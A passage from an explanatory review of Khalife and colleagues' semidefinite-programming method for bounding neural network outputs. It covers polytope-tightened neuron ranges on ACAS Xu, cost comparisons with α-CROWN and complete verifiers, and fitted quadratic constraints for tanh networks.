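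The two gains may overlap. Khalife and colleagues don't report a run with polytope ranges and no coupling, which would have shown whether better ranges can replace the coupling. This matters because the uncoupled program is almost 30 times as fast.

The final program took longer with the tighter ranges, averaging 258 seconds per bound instead of 239, although more stable neurons should mean a smaller matrix. Perhaps the polytopes shrank many ranges but left zero inside them. The paper doesn't report how many neurons were stable before and after the tightening.

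### How much narrower the ranges became

The polytopes reduced the average width of the ranges by 39.3% in the fifth hidden layer and by 61.9% in the sixth. It makes sense that the reduction grows with depth, because the IBP error does too.

Even so, the ranges in the sixth layer were still very loose. Khalife and colleagues then added directions that combine pairs of neurons, like s + t in the example, and the average reduction in the deepest layer reached 96–98%. So the IBP ranges there were at least 25 times too wide on average, and the ranges that gave the figure of 93.1 were still around ten times too wide or more. The paper doesn't report how narrow the output intervals became with the better ranges. A layer of 50 neurons has 4,900 pair directions, which would take about 19 hours at the solver speed reported for the sixth layer.

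All these reductions are measured against IBP, a weak baseline. LayerSDP and several other methods in the previous section start from some form of linear propagation, and α-CROWN takes only 3.1 seconds per network. Running the coupled SDP with α-CROWN's ranges would have shown how much of the gain requires SDPs in the hidden layers. Some of it probably does, since the polytopes must have improved on the ranges that α-CROWN finds by itself. When Khalife and colleagues gave α-CROWN the polytope ranges, its output intervals became about 33% narrower.

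### The cost of the polytopes

The 258 seconds per bound exclude the time for the polytopes, which can be roughly estimated from the paper. With no neurons removed, each layer needs 125 SDPs. These take about 4 seconds in total for the first layer, at the reported 0.03 seconds per SDP, and about 30 minutes for the sixth, at 14.2 seconds per SDP.

The paper gives no figures for the layers in between. If the time per SDP grows by a constant factor from layer to layer, the six layers together take about 42 minutes per network. If it grows by a constant amount, they take about 89 minutes. These estimates cover only solver time and exclude the linear programs, and removing inactive neurons would lower them. The actual wait is shorter because the SDPs within a layer are independent and Khalife and colleagues run them in parallel. Running many at once may have slowed each one down. The uncoupled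 SDP for the output is about as large as the ones in the sixth layer, yet it took only 8.3 seconds.

| Method | Estimated solver time for all ten bounds of one network |
|---|---|
| SDP with exact ReLU constraints | 1.4 minutes |
| SDP with coupled neurons | 40 minutes |
| SDP with coupled neurons and polytopes | 85 to 132 minutes |
| α-CROWN (measured) | 3.1 seconds |

On these figures, the full method takes at least 1,600 times as long as α-CROWN for an interval a quarter as wide.

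Combining α-CROWN with polytope ranges doesn't seem worth the solver time either. A 33% reduction would narrow its interval for the clear-of-conflict score to about 250, but computing the ranges would take an estimated 42 to 89 minutes of solver time. The plain SDP with IBP ranges reaches 182 in less than a minute and a half.

The ranges would be more useful if many later computations could share them. Khalife and colleagues suggest computing them once, before a branch-and-bound search splits the input set, because a range valid for the whole set is also valid for every part of it. But small parts have much narrower true ranges, so the shared ranges become less useful as the search divides the set further.

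### Properties φ₁, φ₃ and φ₄

Khalife and colleagues also verified three of the standard properties on all the networks to which they apply, with φ₁ covering 45 networks and φ₃ and φ₄ covering 42 each. Properties φ₃ and φ₄ concern an intruder directly ahead that is approaching or moving away more slowly than the aircraft. In both cases the network must not advise "clear of conflict", so some other advisory must have a lower score.

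It needn't be the same advisory for every input, which makes this harder to prove than a single inequality. Let Dᵢ be the score of advisory i minus the clear-of-conflict score. It is enough to find nonnegative weights λᵢ, not all zero, for which the SDP can prove

Σᵢ λᵢDᵢ ≤ 0

for every input in the set. If all four differences were positive at some input, the sum would be positive there too. For example, if D₁ = x and D₂ = −x − 0.1 for x in [−1, 1], neither difference is negative throughout, but their sum is always −0.1. Where no weights work for the whole input set, the method splits the set and tries again on each part.

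The paper doesn't give the number of splits or the total time, and the effect of the narrower intervals on φ₁ is hard to judge. If the widths in the table are in the same unit as the limit of 1500, an interval of width 373 proves φ₁ whenever some input in the set has a clear-of-conflict score below 1127. α-CROWN alone would then often prove φ₁. If the networks use rescaled outputs, the limit is smaller, and even the narrowest intervals may require splitting.

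Other verifiers had already proved these properties. In 2017, *Reluplex* proved φ₁ on 41 networks in 110 hours in total and timed out on the other four. It needed about 8 hours for all 42 instances of φ₃ and 3.5 hours for those of φ₄. Verifiers have since become much faster. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that PyRAT took between 1.1 and 2.8 seconds for each of the first 45 ACAS Xu instances, which are φ₁ on the 45 networks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, had similar times.

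These are complete verifiers, which split the problem until they reach a definite answer. Khalife and colleagues acknowledge that such tools can find tighter or even exact output sets given enough time, and describe their own bounds as coming from a single pass without splitting. On these networks, however, a complete verifier can decide whether φ₁ holds in less time than the fastest SDP takes to compute one bound, although the times were measured on different hardware. The ACAS Xu results are therefore stronger evidence that tighter ranges improve an SDP than they are for using an SDP to verify these networks.

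### Tanh networks

The paper also has a benchmark on tanh networks, where the improvement comes from better constraints on the activation function. The usual generic constraints for tanh are the sector [0, 1] and y² ≤ 1. Khalife and colleagues keep y² ≤ 1 and add eight new quadratic inequalities that follow the curve more closely.

They find these by solving a small optimization problem that fits a quadratic function q(v, y) to a section of the curve, so that q is positive at sampled points on the curve and negative at chosen points off it. They fit four functions on the left half of the curve and get the other four by symmetry.

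Samples don't prove that q is nonnegative on the whole curve, so each candidate needs a proof. Khalife and colleagues cut the interval [−20, 20] into ten pieces and approximate tanh on each by a polynomial p with a known error bound ε. They then try to write q as a sum of squares plus terms that are nonnegative whenever v lies in the piece and |y − p(v)| ≤ ε. This is the S-procedure again, with sums of squares instead of numbers as multipliers. If they succeed, q is nonnegative on that piece of the curve, because the curve lies within ε of p.

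The test networks have random weights, 10 to 40 inputs, two to six hidden layers and 16 to 64 neurons per layer, with 100 networks for each of 27 configurations. On average, the SDP with the generic constraints gave intervals 38.7% to 94.8% wider than the SDP with the new constraints. It also took 40% to 95% less time, because it has two multipliers per neuron instead of nine. The table shows four of the configurations, with widths relative to the SDP with the new constraints.

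| Inputs | Hidden layers | New constraints | Generic constraints | α-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 of 16 neurons | 0.59 s | 72.4% wider, 0.36 s | 1.5% narrower, 3.35 s |
| 10 | 6 of 16 neurons | 3.66 s | 94.7% wider, 0.65 s | 24.5% narrower, 23.2 s |
| 40 | 2 of 64 neurons | 17.7 s | 73.0% wider, 2.55 s | 18.7% wider, 3.29 s |
| 40 | 6 of 64 neurons | 378 s | 84.4% wider, 17.6 s | 24.8% wider, 21.7 s |

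Every neuron gets the same nine constraints, valid on [−20, 20], whether its own range is [−1, 1] or [−15, 15], so this gain doesn't depend on individual neuron ranges. IBP only checks that all the pre-activations stay inside that interval. This is fairly easy for tanh. Its outputs stay within [−1, 1], so a pre-activation after the first layer can't exceed the sum of its absolute weights plus its bias, however deep the network is.

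The two ideas could be combined by preparing constraints for several intervals in advance, say [−1, 1], [−3, 3] and [−20, 20], and giving each neuron the set for the narrowest interval that covers its range. The fitting and the proofs would still be done only once. The benchmark also lacks a run with the local sectors from the earlier sections. They need no extra multipliers and might achieve part of the same improvement in much less time.

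The paper does compare its approach with a local sector in a different example, a car suspension whose control force saturates at 100 N. The goal is to find a small ellipsoid that the system never leaves. With constraints fitted to the saturation curve, the ellipsoid's projection onto the state variables has less than a tenth of its volume with the local sector.

The new constraints had a much smaller advantage over other tools on a trained tanh network, an aircraft controller with 27 inputs and two hidden layers of 64 neurons. Their bounds were on average 1.2% tighter than α-CROWN's and 6.4% tighter than NNV's. The SDPs took 28.5 seconds in total, compared with 3.6 seconds for α-CROWN and 18.6 seconds for NNV.
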